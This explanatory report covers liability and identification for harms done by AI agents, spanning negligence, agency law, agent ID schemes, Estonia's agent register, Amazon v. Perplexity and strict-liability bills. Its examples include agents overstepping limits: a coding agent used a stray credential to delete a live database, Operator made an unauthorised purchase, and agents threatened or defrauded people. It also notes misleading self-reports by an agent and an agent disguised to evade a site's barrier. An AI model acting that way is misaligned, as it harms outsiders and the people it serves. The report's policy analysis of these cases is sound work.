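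### Negligence in choosing and supervising

The nurse could also sue for negligence. She would have to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it, and harmed her as a result. An employer can be negligent in how it hires or supervises its employees. Ayres and Balkin apply the same rule to a company that uses a badly trained or badly controlled AI agent. They would extend similar duties to those who design or host the program, which would bring the law closer to product liability.

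Her case looks strong. The company gave the agent a target but no limit on how often it could contact one person, and apparently nobody read the messages. Stories about disobedient agents often turn out to involve this sort of carelessness. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a login problem in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a credential for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The agent chose to do this, but it could do so only because it had access to a credential with that much power.

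Official guidance is making it easier to say what careful supervision involves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, starts from the position that companies that use agents, and the people who oversee the agents, "remain accountable" for what the agents do. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. It also recommends automatic alerts and regular checks on whether the human approvers are still paying attention.

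In May, IMDA issued a longer version with more practical detail. It notes, for example, that reviewers who almost never reject an agent's actions may be approving them without reading them. It also describes how the software company Dayos handles its internal IT requests. An agent resolves about 60 percent of them without an engineer, but only where a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Engineers must approve the agent's fixes for another 30 percent, and the agent does not touch the riskiest 10 percent.

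Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that following the framework is voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for their agents. Courts elsewhere are free to ignore the framework, but a judge who wanted to know what careful companies do could reasonably consult it. The meal-box company would compare badly because it let an agent write to thousands of people with no approvals, limit or audit.

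### Vicarious liability

If a human employee had sent the forty messages, the nurse would not need to prove that the company had been careless. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however well it chose and supervised them. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, and it is the most familiar kind of vicarious liability.

Applying the rule to software runs into two problems. First, an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for the company to answer for. Second, the necessary relationship is missing. In American law, an agency relationship requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other to agree to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to anything. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent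 consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, but suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as systems become more autonomous.

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it would be a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents. Desai is a law professor and Riedl a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech. They argue that agency law controls people's behavior through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which doesn't deter software. They also worry that treating software like a person could lead to it gaining legal personhood, which companies could then use to avoid responsibility. They agree with Ayres and Balkin that humans should answer for agents, but insist that an agent is a tool.

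Desai and Riedl instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as keeping an agent within its authority and loyal to its user. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which programs interact. An agent needs a shop's cooperation to buy blueberries from its website, and the shop can decide what its interface allows. This is a good safeguard against agents that order a thousand pizzas, but it does much less to protect the nurse, because nobody needs her cooperation to send her an email.

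Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest a way around both problems with vicarious liability. They separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who is legally responsible for its conduct, and list factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional. A court using their approach could attribute the forty messages to the company without treating the agent as a person.

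Ayres and Balkin reach much the same result from the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. The company would have had to pay if an employee had harassed the nurse, so it should have to pay when its AI agent does. It is hard to see why replacing the employee should leave the nurse worse off. But this is an argument about what courts ought to do, and the traditional definition of agency is still an obstacle.

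### Promises the agent makes

Contract law governs the offer of half price for life. An agent's promise binds its principal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent could reasonably take them to include. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although the post would have cost $75. Since the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit, the assistant probably had authority to spend the money.

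Apparent authority goes further and covers promises the principal never allowed, if the principal's own behaviour led an outsider to believe, reasonably, that the agent could make them. The meal-box company presented the agent to its customers as able to discuss their subscriptions, so the nurse could reasonably think it was able to offer discounts. Half price for life is generous but not absurd. She could not have relied on an offer that was unreasonable to believe, such as free meals for everyone in her hospital.

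Whether software can legally be an agent matters less for contracts, because some legislatures have already addressed contracts formed by software. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing.

The best-known case about a program's mistaken promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. As Desai and Riedl recount, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused him. The airline suggested to a civil tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages.

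The case shows that people can recover small sums under existing law if they have access to a cheap enough tribunal. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. But it did not rule on apparent authority, and it did not have to decide whether an airline that had taken such care would be liable.

### When the company was careful

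California has since banned the kind of argument Air Canada made. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

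The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The statute removes one defense without creating a new duty. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether somebody else was at fault. A nurse suing for negligence in California would still have to prove that the company was careless.

Now suppose the company had taken precautions. Before launch, it tested the agent on 10,000 simulated cancellations and saw no harassment. It limited the agent to three messages per person and had staff read a sample. But the agent still makes threats in one case in 20,000. A test of 10,000 cases has about a 61 percent chance of missing a fault that rare. If two million people cancel in a year, the agent will threaten about 100 of them.

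The company could have prevented this by having someone read every message first, but negligence law does not require every possible precaution. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, the law requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. At $2 per cancellation, checking would cost the company $4 million a year, and it would prevent $200,000 of harm if each of the 100 victims suffers harm worth $2,000. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. So the company was not negligent, and none of the victims can recover anything from it on that ground.

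The view that existing law is enough is weakest where agents can harm outsiders even when companies take reasonable care. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate that risk, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. This gap may be wider in practice, because an agent's own answers about how it would behave can mislead even a careful operator, as the AISI study of Mythos 5 found.

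The company might plead that nobody could have predicted that an instruction to reduce cancellations would end in threats to a nurse. Defenders of existing law can answer with *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, which argues that excusing a defendant because the route to the harm was novel or obscure misallocates responsibility. That seems right, since anyone who tells an agent to keep customers from leaving should expect that it might pester them. But a company that foresaw the harm and took every sensible precaution against it is still not negligent.

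A better reply is that Ayres and Balkin never confined themselves to negligence. They want the law to cover the decision to use AI at all, so that using an agent nobody can control might itself be careless. That would not help the nurse if the agent is worth more to the company than the $200,000 of harm it does. But their objective standards also include strict liability, and an employer's liability for its employees is strict in the same way. If replacing a human with an AI must not lower the company's duty, the company owes all 100 victims compensation, however careful it was, and the $200,000 becomes an ordinary business expense, like refunds.

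This would close the gap, but only if courts extended vicarious liability to cover the acts of AI agents, which are neither people nor parties to any agreement. Courts have made bolder extensions, but the need for even this modest one means that existing law is not quite enough as it stands. The extension is easier to accept for those who see an agent as a servant rather than a tool, because the owner of an ordinary tool who uses it with care does not usually have to pay for accidents.

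Some proposals would deliberately leave part of the accountability gap open. Desai and Riedl imagine "safe harbor" statutes, under which rigorous tests could show that a company had followed best practice. Ayres and Balkin suggest a similar arrangement for copyright. Such rules reward companies for taking care but leave victims to bear the remaining harm. The law treats many accidents this way, but this is harder to defend when the company profits from the agent and can predict fairly accurately how many people the agent will hurt.

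The gap should also shrink with time. After the first few complaints, the company knows that its agent sometimes threatens people, and it would be careless to change nothing. With 100 victims a year, the company should find out quickly, as long as people complain and someone reads the complaints.

But suppose a thousand small firms rent the same agent from one vendor, and each has 2,000 cancellations a year. There are still about 100 victims, but about 900 of the firms have none, and nearly all the others have one. A firm with a single complaint has little reason to suspect a fault in the agent, and can honestly say it took reasonable care. Only the vendor can see the pattern, and only if the firms pass their complaints on.

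## The view that agents must first be identifiable

Suppose every message from the rented agent carried a label naming the vendor's product. The 100 people it threatened could all put that name in their complaints. A consumer agency, which now sees one complaint against each of 100 unrelated firms, could then trace them all to one faulty product without the vendor's help.

Supporters of identification think the AI that caused a harm has to be identified before anyone can decide who pays for it. They don't necessarily want new rules about who pays. *How to Count AIs* phrases the question of identity as "Which AI Did It?" and describes it as unusually hard to answer. AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. What looks like a single agent is often several running copies built on different models.

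A victim needs to know that the other party is an agent and whose agent it is. The nurse knew both, because the messages came in the meal-box company's name. Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him but not who ran it. The pensioner with the false bill may know neither.

### What an identifier contains

The most developed design comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), makes the general case that societies need information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents did as ways to get this information. One reason it gives for needing the information is diffuse harm. For example, a hiring agent might be slightly biased, and the worst effects might show only when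 someone compares many companies that use such agents.

The second paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), describes what an identifier would look like. It would combine a unique string of characters, like a serial number, with a set of attributes. These can be any useful information about the agent, such as the vendor's name, safety test results, earlier incidents, or which other agent created it. The ID can contain these attributes or link to them.

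An identifier could refer to a model, an account or an instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history. Chan and colleagues choose the instance, and compare it to a particular Boeing 747, which has its own tail number and maintenance record. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if a user gives one of them harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks it. An account number would lump together everything a user's agents do, and agents can share accounts, as they did in the AISI test.

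But instances are short-lived. Under the paper's definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new one. A fraudster who opened a new session for every victim would get a new serial number each time, with no past incidents attached to it. The design addresses this through the attributes, which can list incidents for a single instance, a user, or every version of a system. For diffuse harm, the user and system records matter more than the serial number, because an investigator needs them to find out that 100 threats came from one product or that 100 false bills came from one customer.

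Different parties would see different parts of an ID. The shop, website or other agent in a transaction would receive it directly, while auditors and regulators could get it later from records. Chan and colleagues suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see the user's identity. They admit that anyone with this information could pass it on.

An ID is also worthless if anyone can fake it. The paper describes three attacks:

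- An attacker alters a genuine ID on its way to the reader.
- An attacker invents an ID and pretends that a trusted vendor issued it.
- An attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent.

Ordinary web encryption deals with the first and digital signatures with the second. The third is harder because the ID itself is real. To prove to the reader that the ID belongs to this agent, each action has to carry something that only the genuine agent could have produced. Even then, the reader has to trust whoever issued the ID.

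### Whose agent it is, and what it is like

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of an ID. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal person. This requires checking who the person or company is, then tying that identity to the agent. Certification provides assurance about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or how it handles confidential data.

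Identifying who runs an agent is separate from certifying that the agent works well. A car's registration helps people find the owner after a crash, while its inspection certificate is some evidence that the brakes work. A fraudster could run an agent that passes every certification, and a respectable firm could put its name to an agent that nobody has tested.

Binding is much more useful than certification for establishing who is accountable. It also requires less scientific progress, since banks already check their customers' identities, while nobody can yet guarantee how an agent will behave in general. Certification also has a poor precedent. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy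 sites had more reason to seek certification.

An agent can be bound to its owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when needed, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The person named also need not be responsible for everything, since the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both might each bear part of the responsibility.

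Binding could prevent frauds like Michael Smith's streaming scheme, which needed many accounts that looked like separate listeners. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Chan and colleagues cite the case as a reason for platforms to require binding. If every account had been linked to a verified person, either the platforms could have seen that the accounts belonged to one listener, or Smith would have had to recruit thousands of real people.

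### One purchase

Suppose a village school's secretary tells an agent to buy forty folding chairs for no more than $1,000 in total. Under the full scheme, the agent's vendor gives this instance an ID when it starts. The ID contains a serial number, the names of the vendor and its product, and a certificate confirming that the agent cannot spend over $1,000 without approval. It also contains a reference to the school's verified identity, which an intermediary holds.

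The agent creates a second agent to compare prices and gives it its own ID, which lists the first agent as its parent. The second agent visits twenty shops and reserves forty chairs at each to hold the price. Each shop checks the signature on the ID and accepts the reservation. The first agent then pays the cheapest shop, which checks the spending limit before taking the money. The other nineteen reservations lapse, and each costs the shop about $6 in handling.

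No shop will investigate a loss of $6, and the secretary doesn't know it happened. But if 50,000 customers buy something through the same product, and it behaves the same way every time, shops lose $5.7 million.

Shops have always had some abandoned reservations, and without IDs a shop can't tell that most now come from one product. With IDs, it can complain to the vendor, demand a deposit from that product's agents, or turn them away, all without knowing the school's name. If the school had told its agent to make false reservations out of spite, a court could order the intermediary to reveal the name.

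The scheme does not settle whether the vendor, the school or nobody should pay the $5.7 million. It also works only if shops record the IDs and somebody compares the records. Chan and colleagues treat incident reporting as separate infrastructure, which would have to exist alongside the IDs.

### Signed web requests

Part of this scheme already exists. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, wrote a draft specification called Web Bot Auth for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. The draft builds on RFC 9421, an earlier standard for signing web requests.

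The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to sign a few details, including the domain of the site it is visiting and the times when the signature was made and will expire. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. A thief who copies the signature cannot use it on a different site, because the domain would be wrong, or after it expires.

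OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. That October, the payment company Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature for purchases. The protocol can also add signed information that lets a shop recognise a returning customer.

A basic Web Bot Auth signature does much less than the ID in the chair example. It shows which company's key signed the request, so the chair shop would learn that the visitor came from OpenAI, but not which instance or customer was involved. The signature doesn't have to cover the contents of an order, though a company can include them. In Chan's terms, this is an identifier for a vendor, without certification or binding to the operator. It would be enough to discover that a vendor's agents habitually make false reservations, but not to find a fraudster unless the vendor opened its records.

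*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead proposes a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's action signs a receipt for it. These receipts would help establish what an agent ordered. The paper discusses known limitations, including collusion by the service and the lack of incentives to adopt the protocol. The lack of incentives would apply to the nineteen shops, which would bear the cost of issuing receipts for reservations worth $6 each.

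### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards binding agents to people by law. Its residents already use state-backed digital identities to sign documents and deal with the government. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent could act for a person, company or organisation within set limits, for example by viewing data but not changing it, or by making payments up to a certain sum. People would no longer have to give an assistant all the access they have themselves.

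The draft law would let people enter an "agent code" in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. At first the government meant to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several per person. By late October it had narrowed the plan to one agent for each individual, with a review before any further steps, as reported in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

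That leaves out most of the operators discussed so far. Neither the meal-box company nor the firm that collects unpaid bills could register its agent, and a person with three agents could register only one. Starting small is sensible for an untested system, but this version would teach the government little about diffuse harm, which comes mainly from operators with many agents.

The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft, and no ministry had approved it by the deadline. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Estonian Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

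The most detailed objections came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, said that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to what an Estonian identity card provides. Giving wide powers to agents with weaker protection could reduce the security of the whole system.

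Ansper's objection is close to the third attack in Chan's list. A code in a register shows that a certain person has an agent, but not that the software now asking for a payment is that agent, since anyone who learns the code could attach it to their own software. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove.

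Liina Vahtras, the minister for economic affairs and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name and would not give agents identities of their own, Daily Baltic reported. This addresses a worry about legal personhood, and it is a more modest aim than the "digital identities for AI agents" in the June announcement. It doesn't address Ansper's objection, because a person can't reliably distinguish herself from her agent if a stranger's agent can use her code.

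The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but it still needs a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law. Teige (2026) explains in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, and raises the harder question of who authorised what an agent did. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

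Some Estonian work starts with the services that agents use. The state's Information System Authority (RIA) has a project, described in its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, on how a public institution can verify an agent's authority, allow only suitable actions and keep responsibility clear. An Estonian working group likewise argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce its limits. This seems safer, because a $1,000 limit enforced by a bank holds even if the agent malfunctions or somebody steals its code.

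In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a registry in his AI AGENT Act. The act is a draft, so nobody is required to register.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent may be unwelcome even when its owner is known and has given it full permission. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Once the user logs in to Amazon, the agent searches for products and places orders inside the user's account.

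Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025, under federal and state laws against computer intrusion. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet agent's visits as those of a person using Google's Chrome browser, and had changed Comet to get around a technical barrier Amazon put up. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same rights as the user, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor.

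In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using its Comet agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit then suspended it while considering a longer pause. A preliminary injunction applies only until the case is decided, so none of these orders settled who was right.

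The dispute shows a weakness in the case for identifiers. If an agent announces itself, the sites it visits can turn it away, and some have commercial reasons to do so. Amazon sells ads that are shown to people browsing its pages, and it offers its own shopping assistants. An honest vendor might therefore hide its agents to keep them working. Fewer vendors will want to identify their agents if courts let sites exclude any agent they like. Letting agents pass as people, however, would leave a shop with no way to spot the product that makes false reservations.

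One possible solution is a law that requires agents to identify themselves but forbids large platforms to reject them without a good reason, such as a record of abuse. Chan's papers suggest a gentler approach, in which sites reward agents for identifying themselves. A site might let identified agents skip the puzzles meant to keep bots out, or offer them a separate channel with simpler pages and higher usage limits. This could work for a small shop that wants more customers, but it would appeal less to Amazon, which already has many.

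### Operators who won't register

Fraudsters have no reason to put their names in a register. Supporters of identifiers can reply that if honest operators register, a missing ID becomes a warning sign. This sign is more reliable when more honest operators register.

Suppose that 10,000 agents visit a bank's website and 100 of them belong to fraudsters, who never register. If half of the honest operators register, the bank sees 5,050 agents without an ID, and only 2 percent of these are fraudulent. It can't block them all without losing thousands of customers. If 99 percent of the honest operators register, only 199 agents have no ID, about half of them fraudulent, and the bank can examine each one. An identifier scheme may therefore be nearly useless for years and then suddenly become valuable. This makes the scheme hard to judge from early results, and the first operators to join gain very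 little.

The sum depends on the bank recognising agents that have no ID, and on fraudsters staying outside the scheme. An agent that passes for a human customer would be hidden in a much larger group, and fraudsters could steal an ID or pay a poor student to register for them. Chan and colleagues accept that attackers could steal IDs, and that leaked records would help them choose valuable targets. A stolen ID could also lead investigators to an innocent person, who would have been better off without the scheme.

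Agents on private hardware are another problem, because they have no outside vendor to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help to oversee large deployments of this kind. They would be no help with an agent that someone runs through OpenClaw on a laptop. (Investigators may still find such operators by other means, but that is tracing, not identification.)

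Even an agent on a laptop has to use other people's services to affect anybody. GitHub could require every account that an agent uses to be tied to a verified person whose identity only GitHub can see. Shambaugh would then have had somewhere to take his complaint. A bank could do the same for payments. So where an agent runs matters less as long as the important intermediaries take part. The hardest cases are open systems such as email, where a sender can switch to another host or set one up.

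Such a rule would also affect people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues list threats to personal safety, whistleblowing and the expression of new ideas. For example, an employee might use an agent to send a journalist documents about a dangerous product, and the employer would want to know whose agent it was. Keeping names with an intermediary reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since hackers can steal the names and courts can order the intermediary to disclose them.

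For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people, and have never asked for universal registration. Services could slow down agents without an ID but should still let them in. That seems about right for privacy, but it gives up some protection against fraud, because a patient fraudster can still use the slower service.

### Caller authentication in the United States

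American telephone companies have tried something very similar. For years, software let callers display any number they liked, so a fraudster abroad could appear to be a neighbour or a tax office. Under the TRACED Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required carriers to adopt a system of signed calls known as STIR/SHAKEN. Large carriers had to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and smaller ones followed over the next two years.

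The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number. A C means only that the call entered its network from somewhere else, such as a foreign carrier. The carrier at the other end checks the signature and can use the result to label or block the call. An A is a form of identity binding because a carrier should know the caller's name, even though the person who answers doesn't learn it.

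YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, publishes estimates of the number of automated calls in the United States. The estimates include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders.

| Year | Estimated robocalls |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 58.5 billion |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion |
| 2021 | 50.5 billion |
| 2022 | 50.3 billion |
| 2023 | 55.0 billion |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |

The total for 2024 was about 10 percent lower than in 2019, but 15 percent higher than in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. Judged by volume, signed calls made little difference. But complaints to the FTC about robocalls fell by two thirds, from more than 3.4 million in its 2021 financial year to 1.1 million in 2024. Nobody can say how much of that fall is due to the signatures. Carriers may have got better at blocking the worst calls, but fraudsters also moved to text messages, the authorities cut off some of the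 carriers that had let fraudulent calls into the country, and people may have tired of complaining.

The system did not do more for two fairly clear reasons. First, many calls lose their signature or never get one, because older parts of the telephone network can't carry it. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud, as in the bank example where half of the honest operators are registered. Second, a valid signature doesn't show that a call is honest, because a company that wants to pester people can rent real numbers, give its carrier a real name and get an A for every call.

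Carriers also earn money from the customers they are supposed to check. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls from an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that signed the calls, had given them an A, the highest level of attestation that a caller has the right to use the number displayed.

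Investigators soon traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and the FCC fined him $6 million. The FCC also pursued the carrier, Lingo, which had taken its customer's word that the number was legitimate. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to give a call an A-level attestation only when Lingo itself had supplied the number to the caller.

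## The view that developers and vendors should pay

Lingo Telecom had to pay a penalty over the fake Biden message, even though it did not write the message or choose who would hear it. Some lawyers and policy researchers similarly think that when AI agents cause harm, the companies that can reduce that harm in every copy of an agent at once should pay for it.

In the example of the agent that a thousand small firms rent from one vendor, the agent's threats do about $200,000 of harm a year, and checking every message would cost the firms far more than that. If the vendor could find the fault in its logs and remove it for $50,000, that single repair would reach all thousand firms and prevent $50,000 of harm within three months. But the vendor gains little from making the repair unless somebody charges it for the threats.

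Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers are often the least-cost avoiders for AI agents. Developers control the design, the training data and the safety measures, while most users have neither the expertise nor the access to change how an agent behaves.

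A developer can retrain a model to remove a fault from later versions, while a vendor can read logs, filter messages and close accounts. American bills on the subject mostly name developers, but a vendor is usually better placed to stop a malicious operator, because the fraud shows in the account's activity, not in the model.

### Strict liability

The law already makes people pay for some accidents, such as injuries from blasting with dynamite or from a pet tiger, even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

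Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that negligence is too weak a standard. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a developer used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have released such an unpredictable system at all. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it also has to weigh the decision to release.

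He thinks this matters most for outsiders. A firm whose agent wastes its money can switch to another vendor, but the nurse who received forty messages was not the vendor's customer and cannot do the same.

Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by treating advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, quotes the test for this. The activity must be uncommon and create a "highly significant risk of physical harm". The test fits a model that could help to build a weapon, but it fits false bills badly because they cause no physical harm and agents are no longer uncommon. A legislature would therefore have to impose strict liability for most diffuse harm.

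According to the same summary, victims will be able to trace many AI harms to a specific system, unlike the harm from greenhouse gases, which is diffuse and hard to trace. But diffuse harm by agents often looks more like the harm from greenhouse gases. Even under strict liability, a victim has to show whose agent caused the harm.

Weil adds two measures aimed at catastrophes. Legislatures would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, so a developer would also have to satisfy an insurer before releasing a model. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, when a smaller harm came from the same weakness that might cause a disaster too large to insure. Developers would then pay for the risk of such a disaster in advance, because nobody could collect damages after it happened.

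Under this scheme, a false bill would lead to punitive damages only to the extent that preventing it would also make a disaster less likely. Weil mentions a more familiar use that suits diffuse harm better. Courts typically award punitive damages when a defendant has done a great deal of harm and few victims are likely to win a lawsuit. But existing law reserves them for malice or recklessness, so a vendor that had merely missed a fault would not owe them.

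### Rhode Island's bills

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which everyone who used the agent is innocent. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not prevent or discover the fraud.

Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a victim proved both that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a human had done it and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Where a wrong requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the system had the state of mind the court would infer in a human who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

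As Weil describes it, the bill seems to miss an important kind of diffuse harm. Suppose the meal-box company takes every precaution worth its cost, and so isn't negligent. The company could still foresee that its agent would sometimes threaten people, so the bill wouldn't make the developer liable, and the nurse would get nothing from either of them.

SB 358 died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), a simpler bill that followed, would make developers liable for injuries no matter how careful they had been. It counts a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a developer, but not a vendor that only runs one. It leaves out defamation, so it would probably not have helped Scott Shambaugh. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a developer could defend itself by showing that the AI met the standard of care expected of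 a human doing the same job, or that it failed to perform as expected without acting negligently or intentionally. In March 2026 a committee recommended holding the bill for further study.

### Who shares the blame

Haykel compares liability, which he calls the "stick", with two alternatives: immunity in return for safeguards (the "carrot") and no-fault compensation (the "net"). He sees several obstacles to liability in the United States, including that courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside the strict rules for defective products. Haykel thinks the reasons for this are weaker when software spends money or sends messages by itself.

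A less familiar obstacle is the victim's own share of the fault. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. Suppose a court found him half to blame:

- In 35 states he could recover half his loss, or about $15.72.
- In ten states he would recover nothing, because they reject claims from anyone who is at least half at fault.
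- In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia he would recover nothing even if he were only 1 percent at fault.

South Dakota has its own rule. These differences matter more to the pensioner than to the nurse, who did nothing wrong, because a vendor could say the pensioner should have checked the bill.

Haykel suggests helping victims by shifting the burden of proof. If a plaintiff showed that an injury resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or good industry practice, the court would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had met the relevant standards or, where none existed, had maintained reasonable safeguards.

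### Immunity in return for safeguards

Some bills offer developers protection from lawsuits if they open themselves to inspection. Under California's SB 813, as it stood in 2025, the attorney general would license private bodies to audit and certify developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers, rather than developers, liable for errors made by the AI systems they use. In return, developers would have to publish how their products work and fail.

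Haykel doubts that the auditors would stay strict, because they would need developers as paying clients and might compete for them by being lenient. Operator's unauthorised purchase of eggs also worries him. OpenAI had built safeguards against such purchases and judged the agent fit for a limited release, but the safeguards failed. If a leading developer can't tell whether its own safeguards will work, an outside auditor may not be able to either.

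Of the narrower versions he discusses, the most promising for diffuse harm would protect a certified developer only from lawsuits by the people and companies that chose to use its agent, since those users can negotiate a price or a refund. Outsiders such as the nurse, who never agreed to anything, could still sue.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring proof of who was to blame. The American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a levy on the industry, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Applicants to a similar fund for AI agents would need to show only that the harm happened and was of a kind the fund covers.

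This would help the pensioner, who can prove that she lost $2,000 but not whose agent took it. It would help less with smaller losses. Haykel suggests starting with unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. That is a sensible way to keep costs down, but it would exclude a shop that lost $6 on a reservation. The musician who lost $16 to fake streams would never apply, because she doesn't know about the loss.

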